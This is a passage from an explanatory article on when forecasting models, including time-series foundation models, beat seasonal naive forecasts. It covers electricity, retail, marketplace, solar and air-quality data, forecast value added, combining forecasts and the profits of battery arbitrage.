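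Adding many households together partly cancels out their personal differences. For N households, the standard deviation of these differences is 100%/√N of the average load, so it falls to 10% for 100 households and 1% for 10,000. The weather effect stays at 10%. Suppose also that a temperature forecast predicts the weather effect with a typical error of 2%. The table shows the resulting RMSEs as percentages of average load.

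| Households | Daily rule | True seasonal average | Average plus temperature forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 16% | 14% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 7.9% | 10% | 2.2% |

For one household, predicting average use gives 29% less error than copying yesterday. Adding the temperature forecast barely helps, because it explains only a tiny part of the variation. For 10,000 households, predicting average use is worse than copying yesterday, but using the temperature forecast reduces the error from copying yesterday by 72%.

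This helps explain why covariates didn't improve Chronos-2's household forecasts in FETS, and why a recent average did so well on the three residential buildings in Upper Austria. *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Short-Term Household Electricity Load Forecasting* (2024) compares models with an hourly average of past load instead of a copy of one day. By this reasoning, the average is harder for household models to beat.

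The invented example exaggerates the value of weather data for a region, since covariates reduced Chronos-2's error by only 7% on country and industrial load. The reduction may be small because weather usually changes gradually, so the load of the last few days already reflects much of its effect. Real households also have routines, and some of their unusual behaviour lasts for days, such as when a family goes on holiday, so copying yesterday would work better for them than it does in the table.

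### Which conditions separate wins from losses

The table below counts wins by MAE or MASE, whether or not the difference was statistically significant. For Lago and colleagues' five markets, it includes the eight individual models but not the ensembles.

| Test | Reference | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Prices in five markets, with covariates | Weekly rule | 40 of 40 |
| Prices in four Chinese provinces, Chronos-2 with market data | Daily rule | 8 of 8 |
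| Prices in the same provinces, three foundation models without market data | Daily rule | 8 of 12 |
| Texas load, two weeks of history or less | Weekly rule | 11 of 30 |
| Texas load, three weeks of history or more | Weekly rule | 18 of 18 |
| University building, up to a year of history | Weekly rule | 9 of 9 |

Many of the comparisons use the same days, and researchers chose which models to include, so these counts don't give the probability that a new model will beat the seasonal naive forecast. But every model that lost to it had only past prices or less than three weeks of past load.

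Covariates seem to matter most for price forecasts, because they contain information about tomorrow that past prices don't. For load, history matters more, at least until it covers several weekly cycles. In FETS, Chronos-2's accuracy did not improve noticeably with more than about 2,000 quarter-hours of history, or about three weeks. Hornek and colleagues gave their foundation models only one week of history, so some might have done better with more.

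For a single household, a model can beat repeating yesterday's demand just by averaging out noise, but for a region it has to predict changes that affect everyone. The possible gain is larger for a region.

The horizon matters because the weekly rule's forecasts don't get worse over the first seven days. The rule always copies the value from exactly one week before the target. A model's latest information is at most a day old for a target tomorrow, but nearly a week old for a target at the end of the week. In ChandraMohan K's tests, Chronos-2's median gain over the weekly rule was about half as large for the next week as for the next day. FETS also found that errors grew with the horizon, and began to grow sooner when the models had less history.

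## Is it as hard to beat outside electricity?

The best models beat the seasonal naive forecast in other fields too, often with 20 to 30% less error. Simpler methods vary far more in accuracy. A plain moving average is more accurate than copying the last cycle on some series, but well-known statistical methods do worse than copying on others.

### Hourly and monthly series in the M4 competition

Since 1982, Spyros Makridakis and other researchers have run public forecasting contests called the M competitions. *The M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) reports on the fourth, which compared 61 methods on 100,000 series from finance, industry, demography and other fields. Only 414 series were hourly. Entrants had 700 to 960 hours of history for each and forecast the next 48 hours. The seasonal naive forecast copies the previous day for hourly data and the same month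 of the previous year for monthly data.

M4 ranked methods by an overall weighted average (OWA) of two error measures, each divided by the same measure for a reference forecast. The reference removes the estimated seasonal pattern, repeats the last adjusted value and puts the pattern back. On hourly data, the seasonal naive forecast had a symmetric percentage error of 13.912, against 18.383 for the reference, and a MASE of 1.193, against 2.395. The ratios are 0.757 and 0.498, which give an OWA of 0.628.

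In *Forecasting with sktime*, Löning and Király (2020) reran M4's simpler methods and reproduced the seasonal naive scores exactly. The table shows the OWA scores from their rerun and the published scores of three M4 entries.

| Forecast | Hourly | Monthly |
|---|---|---|
| Plain naive | 3.593 | 1.095 |
| Seasonal naive | 0.628 | 1.146 |
| Simple exponential smoothing | 0.990 | 0.952 |
| Exponential smoothing with a trend | 2.637 | 1.021 |
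| ARIMA | 0.577 | 0.919 |
| Best entry using only machine learning | 0.634 | 0.941 |
| Runner-up | 0.484 | 0.858 |
| Winner | 0.440 | 0.836 |

Löning and Király reran seven statistical methods. All seven beat the seasonal naive forecast on monthly data, but only ARIMA beat it on hourly data. The best entry that relied purely on machine learning, a convolutional neural network, also lost narrowly to the seasonal naive forecast on the hourly series.

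Projecting trends explains some of the hourly losses. The two versions of exponential smoothing in the table adjust for the season in the same way, but one also projects the latest rise or fall in a straight line. Over 48 hours, this made the forecasts much less accurate, raising the score from 0.990 to 2.637.

M4's winner beat the seasonal naive forecast by similar margins on hourly series (30%) and monthly ones (27%). *FFORMPP* (2019) lists the hourly MASE of M4's top three entries as 0.89, 0.81 and 0.87, which is 25 to 32% below the 1.193 scored by copying the previous day.

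Copying last year is still a weak forecast for monthly data. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) compared TimesFM-3 and other foundation models with older methods on 1,000 of M4's monthly series. The seasonal naive forecast had an OWA of 1.161, compared with 0.831 for M4's runner-up. Four of the original M4 entries were more accurate than every foundation model in the test.

### Why an untuned network lost to copying yesterday

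Two small models did much worse than M4's leading entries on the hourly series. In *SynForecast*, Sprangers, Challu and colleagues (2026) tested a neural network called NHITS and a LightGBM model, training some versions on the M4 series and others only on artificial series. For hourly data, each model received the latest 48 hours and forecast the next 48. They repeated the test 30 times with different samples of 300 series.

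They also ran AutoETS, which picks a form of exponential smoothing for each series. The table compares its MASE with the seasonal naive forecast's when both had the full history. Unlike the M4 organisers, Sprangers and colleagues gave daily data a weekly cycle and weekly data a yearly one.

| Data | What the seasonal naive forecast copies | Seasonal naive | AutoETS | AutoETS's error compared with seasonal naive |
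|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly | Previous day | 1.195 | 1.603 | +34% |
| Daily | Previous week | 1.441 | 1.205 | −16% |
| Weekly | Previous year | 1.218 | 0.572 | −53% |
| Monthly | Previous year | 1.260 | 0.953 | −24% |
| Quarterly | Previous year | 1.595 | 1.161 | −27% |

On hourly data, the seasonal naive forecast beat AutoETS and the two learned models. The network trained only on artificial series had 2.4 times the seasonal naive forecast's error with 96 hours of history and 5.4 times with the full history.

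The main cause was the artificial data. Sprangers and colleagues measured how much of each series' variation, after removing the trend, came from a repeating daily pattern, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The typical M4 hourly series scored 0.92, but the artificial series averaged only 0.03. When the researchers added daily and weekly cycles to the artificial data, the network's error fell by 43 to 62%, but it was still 1.3 to 2.0 times the seasonal naive forecast's.

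The network only ever received 48 hours of data, but it did worse with a longer history because of how the data was scaled. Sprangers and colleagues standardised each input using the average and spread of the whole history, so a longer history changed the numbers that went into the network. When they standardised each 48-hour input separately, the network's error stayed at about twice the seasonal naive forecast's, whatever the length of the history.

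A network trained directly on the hourly series did better. After 300 training steps, its MASE was 1.412, about 18% above the seasonal naive forecast's. In the ten runs that continued to 1,000 steps, its MASE fell to 1.192, against 1.188 for the seasonal naive forecast. Much of the seasonal naive forecast's apparent advantage therefore came from stopping the training early. Still, the longer training only produced a tie, while M4's best entries had already shown gains of 25% or more on these series.

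### From a retailer's total sales to a single product

In the fifth M competition, in 2020, teams forecast the daily unit sales of 3,049 products in ten stores of the American retailer Walmart for the next 28 days (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020, *The M5 Accuracy competition*). They had more than five years of past sales, as well as prices, promotions and a calendar of events. Adding up the products by department, store, state and so on gave 42,840 series. The seasonal naive forecast repeated the sales from the same weekday of the last known week.

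The organisers scored each series with the root-mean-square scaled error (RMSSE):

RMSSE = √(mean squared forecast error ÷ mean squared change from one day to the next in the training data)

Each series is scored on squared errors because many of the products sell nothing on most days. For such a product, forecasting zero every day can give the lowest mean absolute error, which doesn't help a shop decide how much to stock. The overall score gives more weight to series with higher dollar sales.

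Of the 5,507 teams, 48.4% beat the plain naive forecast, 35.8% beat the seasonal naive forecast, and 7.5% beat the organisers' best benchmark, which used an automatically chosen exponential smoothing model for each product in each store.

The benchmarks were probably easier to beat than these percentages suggest. More than half of the teams, 2,939, submitted forecasts only in the practice phase, and the other 2,568 took part in the final phase. If all 1,972 teams that beat the seasonal naive forecast were among those 2,568, their share would be 77%. Some teams also chose a final entry that was not their best submission. If each team's best submission had counted, 48.8% of all teams would have beaten the seasonal naive forecast.

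The table shows how the scores changed with the level of aggregation.

| Forecast | All sales | One store | One department in one store | One product in one store | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain naive | 1.967 | 1.880 | 1.764 | 1.253 | 1.752 |
| Seasonal naive | 0.560 | 0.718 | 0.888 | 1.176 | 0.847 |
| Moving average | 0.891 | 0.931 | 0.988 | 0.938 | 0.956 |
| Best exponential smoothing | 0.426 | 0.580 | 0.728 | 0.915 | 0.671 |
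| Winning entry | 0.199 | 0.400 | 0.573 | 0.884 | 0.520 |

Walmart's total sales have a clear weekly pattern, so copying last week had 37% less error than a moving average, which ignores the day of the week. For a single product in one store, however, the moving average had 20% less error. If a shop happened to sell four packs of batteries last Tuesday, that is weak evidence about next Tuesday, and averaging several days reduces the effect of chance.

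The winning entry, by a South Korean undergraduate, averaged forecasts from many LightGBM models. For single products, its error was 25% lower than the seasonal naive forecast's but only 6% lower than the moving average's. The moving average, which ignores weekdays, prices and promotions, therefore achieved about four fifths of the winner's improvement over the seasonal naive forecast.

Makridakis and colleagues ran one exponential smoothing benchmark with and without two calendar inputs: the number of states where customers could use food-assistance benefits that day, and whether there was a special event. These inputs cut the error for total sales by 26% but made no real difference for single products. Similarly, extra inputs improved electricity load forecasts for regions but not for households.

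### A marketplace where copying last year fails

Copying a single customer's past spending can work even less well. In *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, Islam and Mohammed (2026) tested 25 forecasting methods on data from their employer, Field Nation. The company runs an online marketplace where businesses hire technicians for on-site work, and the data cover the value of the work each business bought each month from January 2021 to July 2026. At eight dates, each method forecast the next six months for businesses with at least 13 months of history, 1,887 in all.

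Their main measure is also a root-mean-square scaled error, but it divides by the error of the seasonal naive forecast instead of the plain naive forecast. The seasonal naive forecast scored 1.100, so the denominator apparently came from the training data, as it does in MASE. A method had to score below 1.100, not below 1, to beat the seasonal naive forecast.

| Forecast | RMSSE | Rank out of 25 |
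|---|---|---|
| DeepAR, a neural network trained on all the businesses together | 0.806 | 1 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 0.831 | 3 |
| Three-month weighted average | 0.850 | 7 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.852 | 8 |
| Seasonal naive, adjusted for recent growth | 1.090 | 23 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.100 | 24 |
| Prophet | 1.231 | 25 |

DeepAR had 27% less error than the seasonal naive forecast, which copies last year. The weighted average of recent months had 23% less, so most of the gain again didn't require a complicated model.

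Field Nation used the growth-adjusted version in production. This was sensible for the marketplace's total revenue, where the method ranked second of 19 and none was significantly better. In a typical month the total moved by 7% of its average level, while the typical business's spending moved by 32%. If a chain hired technicians to install new tills in all its shops last March, a seasonal naive forecast predicts the same spending this March, although the tills are already in place. Such one-off projects largely cancel out across thousands of businesses.

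Islam and Mohammed checked whether this was specific to their company by running a smaller set of methods on monthly totals of the Walmart data. The growth-adjusted version ranked first of seven for total sales and last of seven for single products in single stores. It needed heavy aggregation to do well on the marketplace data too. When they split the marketplace into just five groups, each with more than a thousand businesses, its average rank fell from fifth to twelfth of 19.

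Noise is probably only part of the explanation. Even for businesses that bought work often and in similar amounts, the growth-adjusted version ranked only 22nd of 25. Many of these businesses may have no yearly cycle to copy.

### Foundation models on solar power and polluted air

On public benchmarks that cover many kinds of series, current foundation models beat the seasonal naive forecast comfortably on average. Chronos-2's average ratio on fev-bench, for example, was 0.645. Haugland and colleagues tested three recent models on IND-Eval's 187 tasks, which come from nine sources, including oil wells, power grids and a train's air compressor. The average ratios were 0.713 for TimesFM-3, 0.755 for Chronos-2 and 0.779 for TiRex-2.

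On average, no model did worse than the seasonal naive forecast for any of the nine sources, but the gains varied widely. The ratios ranged from 0.35 to 0.41 for the air compressor, from 0.68 to 0.72 for electricity use, and from 0.90 to 0.92 for offshore drilling.

For solar power, the ratios were between 0.87 and 0.91, so even the best model improved on copying by only 13%. The sun's path barely changes from one day to the next, so copying yesterday's output captures it without any fitting. Most of the remaining error comes from clouds, which a model can't predict well from past output alone. Weather forecasts can help, as they did for Chronos-2 in the tests by Obermeier and colleagues.

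The gains on solar power look much larger when the models forecast a range of outcomes, with the ratios falling to between 0.48 and 0.52. A copied value has no range, so this comparison also depends on how the researchers built one around it.

Air pollution also follows a daily cycle driven by traffic, heating and sunlight, but it depends on the weather and local emissions too. In *Air Quality Arena*, Bharadwaj, Gupta and Arjunan (2026) tested 11 foundation models and six other methods, including the seasonal naive forecast, on hourly readings of six pollutants in seven countries. Each model forecast the next 24 hours from one week of readings, without weather data.

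Ten of the 11 foundation models beat the seasonal naive forecast on average. The best was VisionTS++, which turns each series into an image and uses a model pretrained on pictures. It had a ratio of 0.779, with TimesFM 2.5 and Chronos-2 close behind at 0.783 and 0.793. Only Kairos did worse than the seasonal naive forecast, with a ratio of 1.012. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that its design suits much longer histories than one week.

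Models trained on the pollution data had smaller gains, and some failed to beat the seasonal naive forecast on particular kinds of series. LightGBM and the simple linear model DLinear had larger errors than the seasonal naive forecast on sulphur dioxide. DLinear and PatchTST failed to beat it on Indian stations, where pollution was especially heavy and forecasts were among the least accurate. These models had trained on past readings from the same networks, so unfamiliar data doesn't explain their poor results.

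Bharadwaj and colleagues kept stations with up to 30% of their readings missing, and filled the gaps using each series' estimated seasonal pattern. If the test data included many filled-in values, the test would have been somewhat easier for a model that learned the same smooth pattern.

### Regular cycles, noise and trends

The table below shows each method's error divided by the seasonal naive forecast's error. It uses MASE for M4 and air quality, and RMSSE for the others, so small differences between rows don't mean much.

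| Series | Simple method | Simple method's ratio | Leading model's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| M4, hourly | Simple exponential smoothing | 2.00 | 0.75 |
| M4, monthly | Simple exponential smoothing | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Walmart, total sales | Moving average | 1.59 | 0.36 |
| Walmart, one product in one store | Moving average | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Marketplace, one business | Three-month weighted average | 0.77 | 0.73 |
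| Air quality, hourly | AutoETS | 0.89 | 0.78 |

Apart from Walmart's total sales, the leading models' ratios are all between 0.70 and 0.78. The simple methods' ratios range from 0.77 to 2.00, and most of that spread depends on how regular the cycle is compared with the noise.

The strength measure from *SynForecast* makes this easy to calculate. Suppose a series has no trend and a total variance of 100, of which a share S comes from the repeating pattern and the rest is noise, unrelated from one cycle to the next. Always predicting the overall average gives a mean squared error of 100. Copying the last cycle gives an error of 200(1 − S) because, as before, it includes the noise twice.

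Copying has a squared error of 16 when S is 0.92, as in the typical M4 hourly series, and 194 when S is 0.03. It beats the overall average when S is above 0.5. It can also do so at a lower S if unusual values tend to last from one cycle to the next, as they do in electricity prices.

On such a series, averaging many past cycles instead of copying one roughly halves the squared error, which lowers the root-mean-square error by about 29%. Gains of 20 to 30% on noisy series may therefore come mostly from averaging.

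Islam and Mohammed also tested 304 series of monthly visitor nights in Australia, which are seasonal and much smoother than the sales of a single product. The growth-adjusted seasonal naive forecast ranked last of seven methods on the individual series, but only one of the other six was significantly better, compared with all six on single Walmart products.

Trends matter most when the cycle is a year long. Suppose a monthly series grows by one unit a month and the forecast covers the next 18 months, as in M4. The seasonal naive forecast is 12 units too low for the first 12 months and 24 too low for the last six, an average of 16. The plain naive forecast, which repeats the latest month's value, is too low by one unit in the first month and 18 in the last, an average of 9.5. It is therefore more accurate unless the seasonal swings are large enough to make up the difference. This probably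 explains why the plain naive forecast had the better OWA on M4's monthly data.

Adjusting the copied value for growth should help with yearly cycles only if growth is the main problem. For individual businesses in the marketplace, the adjustment lowered the seasonal naive forecast's error by less than 1%.

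## Is a model that loses to the naive forecast worthless?

Some models in these tests, such as LightGBM in two Chinese provinces and AutoETS on M4's hourly series, were less accurate than a copied past value. The argument for discarding them is that copying a value is free, while a model requires spending on data and software and takes up people's time. The model's larger forecast errors also cost money.

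Write E for the average error, c for the cost of each unit of error and K for the cost of running the model. Switching from the naive forecast to the model changes profit by

c(E_naive − E_model) − K

If the model has the larger error, the formula gives a negative value however little the model costs. But the formula makes three assumptions, any of which can fail: that the forecaster must choose one forecast or the other, that the model's error will stay the same, and that a unit of error costs the same whichever forecast it comes from.

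### Forecast value added

Businesses know this argument as forecast value added. Mike Gilliland's *FVA* (2013) defines the term as the change in forecast error that comes from a step or person in a company's forecasting process. In his example, the average error is 50% for a naive forecast, 40% for the company's software, and 42% for the final forecast, after managers have changed the software's figures. The software therefore reduced the error by ten percentage points, and the managers' changes added two back. Gilliland treats the naive forecast as a placebo and asks "why bother?" with a process that can't beat it.

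Gilliland reports the same pattern at Newell Rubbermaid, a consumer-goods company, where analysts found that the software added 5 points and the managers' changes took away 2. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that such changes typically improved accuracy for only just over half of products. Upward changes were more likely to do harm, but large downward ones usually helped, so a company that banned all changes would lose useful ones too.

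Company forecasts often lose to a naive forecast. Morlidge's *How Good Is a "Good" Forecast?* examined eight businesses' forecasts for about 17,500 products, over 29 weeks or months on average. For 52% of the products, the company's forecast had a larger error than the plain naive forecast. The share ranged from 42% in the best of nine samples to 62% in the worst. Morlidge didn't test a seasonal naive forecast, so the share that would lose to one is unknown.

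If the company and naive forecasts were equally accurate in the long run, about half of the products would lose in any test through luck alone. These results therefore don't mean that the companies should have switched half of their products to copied values. In each sample, the median product's error was between 0.94 and 1.06 times the naive forecast's, so the companies were probably getting little for their money overall. But a product's forecast that lost in one period might win in the next. Gilliland conceded in a later SAS blog post, *A naive forecast is not necessarily bad* (2014), that nobody knows in advance where the naive forecast will win.

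The error measure may also have made the naive forecast look better than it was. At least a third of the sales figures in Morlidge's data were zero. Suppose a product has a one-in-three chance of selling 30 units each month and otherwise sells nothing. Copying last month's sales gives an MAE of 13.3 units. Forecasting the true average of 10 units every month gives the same MAE, even though it halves the mean squared error from 400 to 200.

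In a warehouse, the cost of forecast errors is fairly predictable. Morlidge points out that a business that replaces whatever it sold is in effect using a naive forecast, and that the safety stock it needs depends on the size of the errors. A model with larger errors than the naive forecast requires more safety stock, so there is a strong case for dropping it.

Acting on a plain naive forecast can cause abrupt changes in plans. Gilliland imagines a company that sells 1,000 units in the last week of the year and 100 in the first week of the next. Using this forecast, the company would plan to supply 1,000 units a week for a whole year, then one week later cut the plan to 100 units a week. Gilliland recommends a steadier fallback, such as a moving average or a seasonal naive forecast, and would accept one that was slightly less accurate than the plain naive forecast.

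### Averaging a losing model with the naive forecast

A forecaster can also use both forecasts. Their average can be more accurate than either, even if the model loses on its own.

Write a for the standard deviation of the naive errors, b for that of the model's errors and ρ for the correlation between the two, and assume that both sets of errors average zero. If the model gets a weight of w and the naive forecast gets 1 − w, the combined error has a variance of

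(1 − w)²a² + w²b² + 2w(1 − w)ρab

With w = 0, this is a², the variance of the naive forecast's errors. Giving the model a small weight changes it by about 2w(ρab − a²). This is a reduction if ρab is less than a², or

ρ < a/b

A model that loses to the naive forecast can still improve a weighted average of the two if the correlation between their errors is below the ratio of the naive error's standard deviation to the model error's. The weight on the model that minimizes the variance of the combined error is (a² − ρab)/(a² + b² − 2ρab), where a and b are the standard deviations of the naive and model errors and ρ is their correlation.

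Suppose the naive forecast has an error variance of 1 and the model has one of 1.2. The model loses on its own, but a suitably weighted average of the two forecasts can still beat the naive forecast if the correlation between their errors is below 0.91, the ratio of the naive forecast's error standard deviation to the model's.

| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the model | Error variance with best weight | Error variance with equal weights |
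|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 1.04 |

At a correlation of 0.3, the losing model reduces the error variance by 29% and the root-mean-square error by 16%. At a correlation of 0.9, it still passes the test, but both reductions are less than 0.1%.

The model's errors are often highly correlated with the naive forecast's because both miss the same surprises. If a power station fails after both forecasts are made, the price will be higher than either forecast. A model that uses wind forecasts should have less correlated errors than one that uses only past prices, since it gets some days right that the naive forecast gets wrong, and vice versa.

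The forecaster also has to estimate the weights, which adds error. The economist Graham Elliott calls it a long-standing puzzle that simple averages do so well against weights based on the correlations in the data, which should in theory be more accurate. In the table, equal weights lose very little accuracy unless the correlation is high, and they beat the naive forecast used alone at any correlation below 0.82.

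Averaging forecasts doesn't always help. In *Data-driven Calibration Sample Selection and Forecast Combination in Electricity Price Forecasting*, Serafin and Nitka (2025) fitted the same price regression to six different lengths of history and averaged the forecasts. In Germany, the average had a root-mean-square error 5% to 18% lower, depending on the year, than the regression fitted to two years of data. In New England in 2024, its error was 3% higher.

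A forecaster should also check whether averaging the naive forecast with a second naive forecast would reduce the error as much as averaging it with the model. On the invented Wednesday in the first table, averaging the daily and weekly rules reduced the MAE from 3.8 euros to 2.0. Suppose that averaging the naive forecast with a model lowers the error variance from 1 to 0.71, but averaging it with a second naive forecast lowers it to 0.75. The model's contribution is then a reduction of 0.04, not 0.29.

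### Useful information in a model that loses

A regression can lose to the daily rule because of estimation noise, even if it contains that rule as a special case and its other inputs are informative. Clark and West propose an adjustment that subtracts the error this noise is expected to add from the regression's error.

Write n for the naive forecast, f for the model's forecast and y for the outcome. The model's error is the naive error minus the model's adjustment to the copied value:

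y − f = (y − n) − (f − n)

Squaring both sides and averaging over the test period gives

average (y − n)² − average (y − f)² = 2 × average (y − n)(f − n) − average (f − n)²

The left side is the model's advantage in mean squared error. If the extra inputs are useless, the adjustments have nothing to do with where the price goes, so the first term on the right is about zero. The second term still counts against the model. Clark and West add it back, which leaves

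adjusted advantage = 2 × average (y − n)(f − n)

This is positive if the model's forecast tends to differ from the copied price in the same direction as the actual price does. The four invented days below show how a model can do this and still lose to the naive forecast.

| Day | Outcome minus copied price | Model's adjustment | Model's error | Error with half the adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
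| 1 | +4 | +9 | −5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −2 | −6 | +4 | +1 |
| 3 | +6 | +1 | +5 | +5.5 |
| 4 | −4 | −10 | +6 | +1 |

The naive forecast's mean squared error is 18, and the model's is 25.5. But the model gets the direction right every day and usually moves too far. Doubling the products of the first two columns gives 72, 24, 12 and 80, so the adjusted advantage is their mean, 47. Halving each adjustment, which is the same as averaging the model with the naive forecast, lowers the mean squared error to 8.1.

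To test whether the advantage could be luck, a researcher divides the mean of those four numbers by its standard error, here 47/17 = 2.76, though in practice four days would be far too few. Clark and West recommend a threshold of 1.282 for a test at the 10% level and 1.645 at the 5% level. In their 48 sets of simulations with useless extra inputs, the 10% test wrongly favoured the larger model between 5% and 10% of the time.

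If both sets of errors average zero, the adjusted advantage equals 2(a² − ρab), which is positive exactly when ρ is less than a/b, the condition for averaging to help. A clearly positive result therefore suggests giving the model some weight in an average, even if it loses on its own.

It doesn't show how much the forecaster would gain. In the earlier example with r = 0.9, ten coefficients and 100 days of data, the regression's squared error was 0.009V larger than the naive forecast's. The adjustment turns this loss into an expected advantage of 0.020V, although a forecaster who knew the true coefficients would gain only 0.010V.

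Clark and West worked out their thresholds for regressions fitted by least squares. A foundation model that runs without further training has no coefficients to estimate on the new series, so noise from estimating coefficients can't explain why it loses to the naive forecast.

### What a battery earns from a forecast

Some decisions depend on only one aspect of a forecast. Lipiecki and Weron (2026), in *Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage*, calculated what a battery owner would have earned from different day-ahead price forecasts. The battery holds 1 megawatt-hour, loses 5% of the energy when charging and another 5% when discharging, and costs 25 euros per cycle to run. The owner picks one hour in which to buy electricity and a later hour in which to sell it. The predicted profit is

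0.95 × selling price − buying price/0.95 − 25

The owner chooses the two hours with the highest predicted profit and trades only if that profit is positive. In the "unlimited-bid" version, the orders have no price limit, so they go through at whatever price the auction sets.

The table applies this rule to the invented Wednesday. It includes the model from the scoring example, with an MAE of 2.0 euros, and a new forecast that is 30 euros too high in every hour. The five hours form ten pairs to put in order of price.

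| Forecast | MAE | Pairs in the right order | Hours chosen | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 2.0 | 10 | Buy at 13, sell at 19 | €38.0 |
| Daily rule | 3.8 | 10 | Buy at 13, sell at 19 | €38.0 |
| Weekly rule | 5.8 | 9 | Buy at 3, sell at 19 | €31.7 |
| Plain naive | 23.0 | None (all equal) | No trade | €0 |
| 30 euros too high | 30.0 | 10 | Buy at 13, sell at 19 | €38.0 |

The forecast that is 30 euros too high earns as much as perfect foresight would, because adding the same amount to every price doesn't change which hours are cheap and which are expensive. The weekly rule has a much smaller error but puts hours 3 and 13 in the wrong order, which costs 17% of the profit.

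Lipiecki and Weron found something similar using real prices from 2021 to 2025. Moirai-2 received only the past year's prices. TabPFN-3, a foundation model for tabular data, also received forecasts of load and renewable output, along with fuel and carbon prices. The profits below are for unlimited bids.

| Market | Moirai-2's MAE | TabPFN-3's MAE | Moirai-2's profit | TabPFN-3's profit | Profit with perfect foresight |
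|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 21.84 | 12.59 | €121,823 | €131,919 | €143,474 |
| Poland | 18.21 | 13.25 | €100,886 | €106,685 | €123,439 |
| Spain | 15.33 | 11.18 | €60,600 | €64,261 | €77,558 |

In Germany, Moirai-2's MAE was 73% higher than TabPFN-3's, but its profit was only about 8% lower. Moirai-2 also earned more than TimesFM-2.5 in Poland and Spain, although TimesFM-2.5 had the lower MAE in both countries.

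Price levels matter more if the owner sets price limits. In a more cautious strategy, the owner refuses to pay more than a high percentile of the forecast for the buying hour, or to accept less than a low percentile for the selling hour. A forecast that is 30 euros too high could then set the minimum selling price above the real price, and the trade wouldn't happen. In Germany, with the tightest limits, a neural network designed for electricity prices earned 7% more than TabPFN-3, even though TabPFN-3's MAE was 14% lower.

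Serafin and Nitka used a similar battery and also found that the most accurate forecasts weren't the most profitable. Their main method fits a regression to past days that resemble the current one. In Germany it had the lowest root-mean-square error of seven methods in every year from 2021 to 2024, but it never earned the highest profit. Some of the other cases where a more accurate forecast earned less may be luck. In New England in 2023, averaging many regressions reduced the error by 5% compared with using one and halved the profit, but the two methods made only about 25 and 18 trades.

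### Trading on copied prices

Neither of these battery studies includes a naive forecast, so readers can't tell how much of the profit an owner could have earned by using past prices as the forecast. The ARIMA study of Spain and California has the same gap.

Sioshansi, Denholm and colleagues (2009), in *Estimating the value of electricity storage in PJM*, used data from 2002 to 2007 to study the profits of a storage device too small to affect prices. Scheduling the device using recent past prices earned nearly as much as scheduling it with perfect foresight. There was little wind and solar power in that period, so the cheap and expensive hours probably changed less from day to day than they do now.

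Naive forecasts can do much worse in intraday markets, where prices respond to news that arrives after the day-ahead auction. In *Improving Algorithmic Trading for BESS on Intraday Electricity Markets*, which covers 2023 and 2024, the batteries that take longest to discharge earned roughly half of the profit possible with perfect foresight when they traded on a naive intraday forecast. The fastest batteries, which can profit from brief price swings, earned only about a fifth.

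*When Forecast Accuracy Fails* (2026), another study of battery trading, describes a related problem. Repeating yesterday's quarter-hourly intraday prices can give a fairly low MAE in a stable market, but the rank correlation with the real prices is close to zero. Rank correlation is the share of price pairs that the forecast puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. A model could therefore lose to the naive forecast on MAE and still be much more useful to a battery owner. The owner can also try using the hourly prices already set by the day-ahead auction as another free forecast.

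Even for the same battery, one forecast can lose more revenue per euro of error than another. *Optimized Operation of Standalone Battery Energy Storage Systems* (2025) covers a battery that used commercial price forecasts in May 2024. The day-ahead forecast had an MAE of 10.65, and the battery earned 7% less in that market than it would have with perfect foresight. The forecast for a later intraday auction had an MAE of 14.94, which is 40% higher, but the battery earned 34% less there than it would have with perfect foresight.

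A model with a larger MAE isn't necessarily less useful. But if a battery owner runs the daily rule through the same trading calculation and the model also earns less than the rule, the argument that the model is worthless applies again, based on profit instead of accuracy.

### When a winning model isn't worth having

A model can also beat the naive forecast and still not be worth its cost. On the invented Wednesday, the model's error was almost half the daily rule's, but both led to the same trade and the same 38 euros, so an owner who had paid for the model would have been worse off that day.

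A model's value also depends on the size of the business using it. In Germany, a 1 megawatt-hour battery earned 10,096 euros more over five years with TabPFN-3's forecasts than with Moirai-2's. That is about 2,000 euros a year, which wouldn't pay for much of an engineer's time. For a 100 megawatt-hour battery, the advantage would be about 200,000 euros a year, provided that its trades didn't move the price.

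Doherty (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of the Assumptions of Forecast Value Added*, quotes a similar warning from Gilliland, who doubted that a one-percentage-point improvement would justify hiring an analyst to review every forecast. Doherty goes further, arguing that companies should measure errors in money from the start, since a more accurate forecast can reduce profit after its costs are included. Doherty works for Lokad, which sells supply-chain software based on that approach, but the battery results support the basic point.

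Profit is also a flawed measure, because it depends on one trading strategy and a few trades can decide it. In Serafin and Nitka's German results, a different method earned the most in each of the four years. A forecaster who chose a model on one year's profit could easily pick the luckiest one, so a long test of accuracy is still useful alongside profit.

Computing power is often a small part of a model's cost. Serafin and Nitka's main method took 15 minutes on a personal computer to produce four years of New England forecasts, while a simpler version took 1.3 seconds. Even the slower method needed less than a second for each day it forecast. Large foundation models can be more expensive to run. Lipiecki and Weron describe work by Lettner and colleagues, who concluded that the models' modest gains on German prices should be weighed against their much greater computing needs. In either case,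 data subscriptions and staff time may cost more than computing.

Some models also win mainly because the benchmark is weak. The EnergyBench price model, for example, easily beat the weekly rule but barely beat the daily one. A buyer who could copy yesterday's prices instead would have little reason to pay for that model.

The argument that survives compares the best decisions someone can make with the model and the best they can make without it. Both sides may use any copying rule and any average of forecasts. The model is worth having if

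value with the model − value without it > K

where K is again the cost of running it. A loss to the naive forecast on MAE is then a warning to check what the model contributes, and a win doesn't remove the need to check.

A model that loses to the naive forecast is sometimes not worth keeping. For example, a warehouse manager might need one forecast for each product and have to hold more spare stock when errors are larger. If the model clearly loses to the naive forecast over a long test, and so does the average of the two, the manager has little reason to keep paying for the model.

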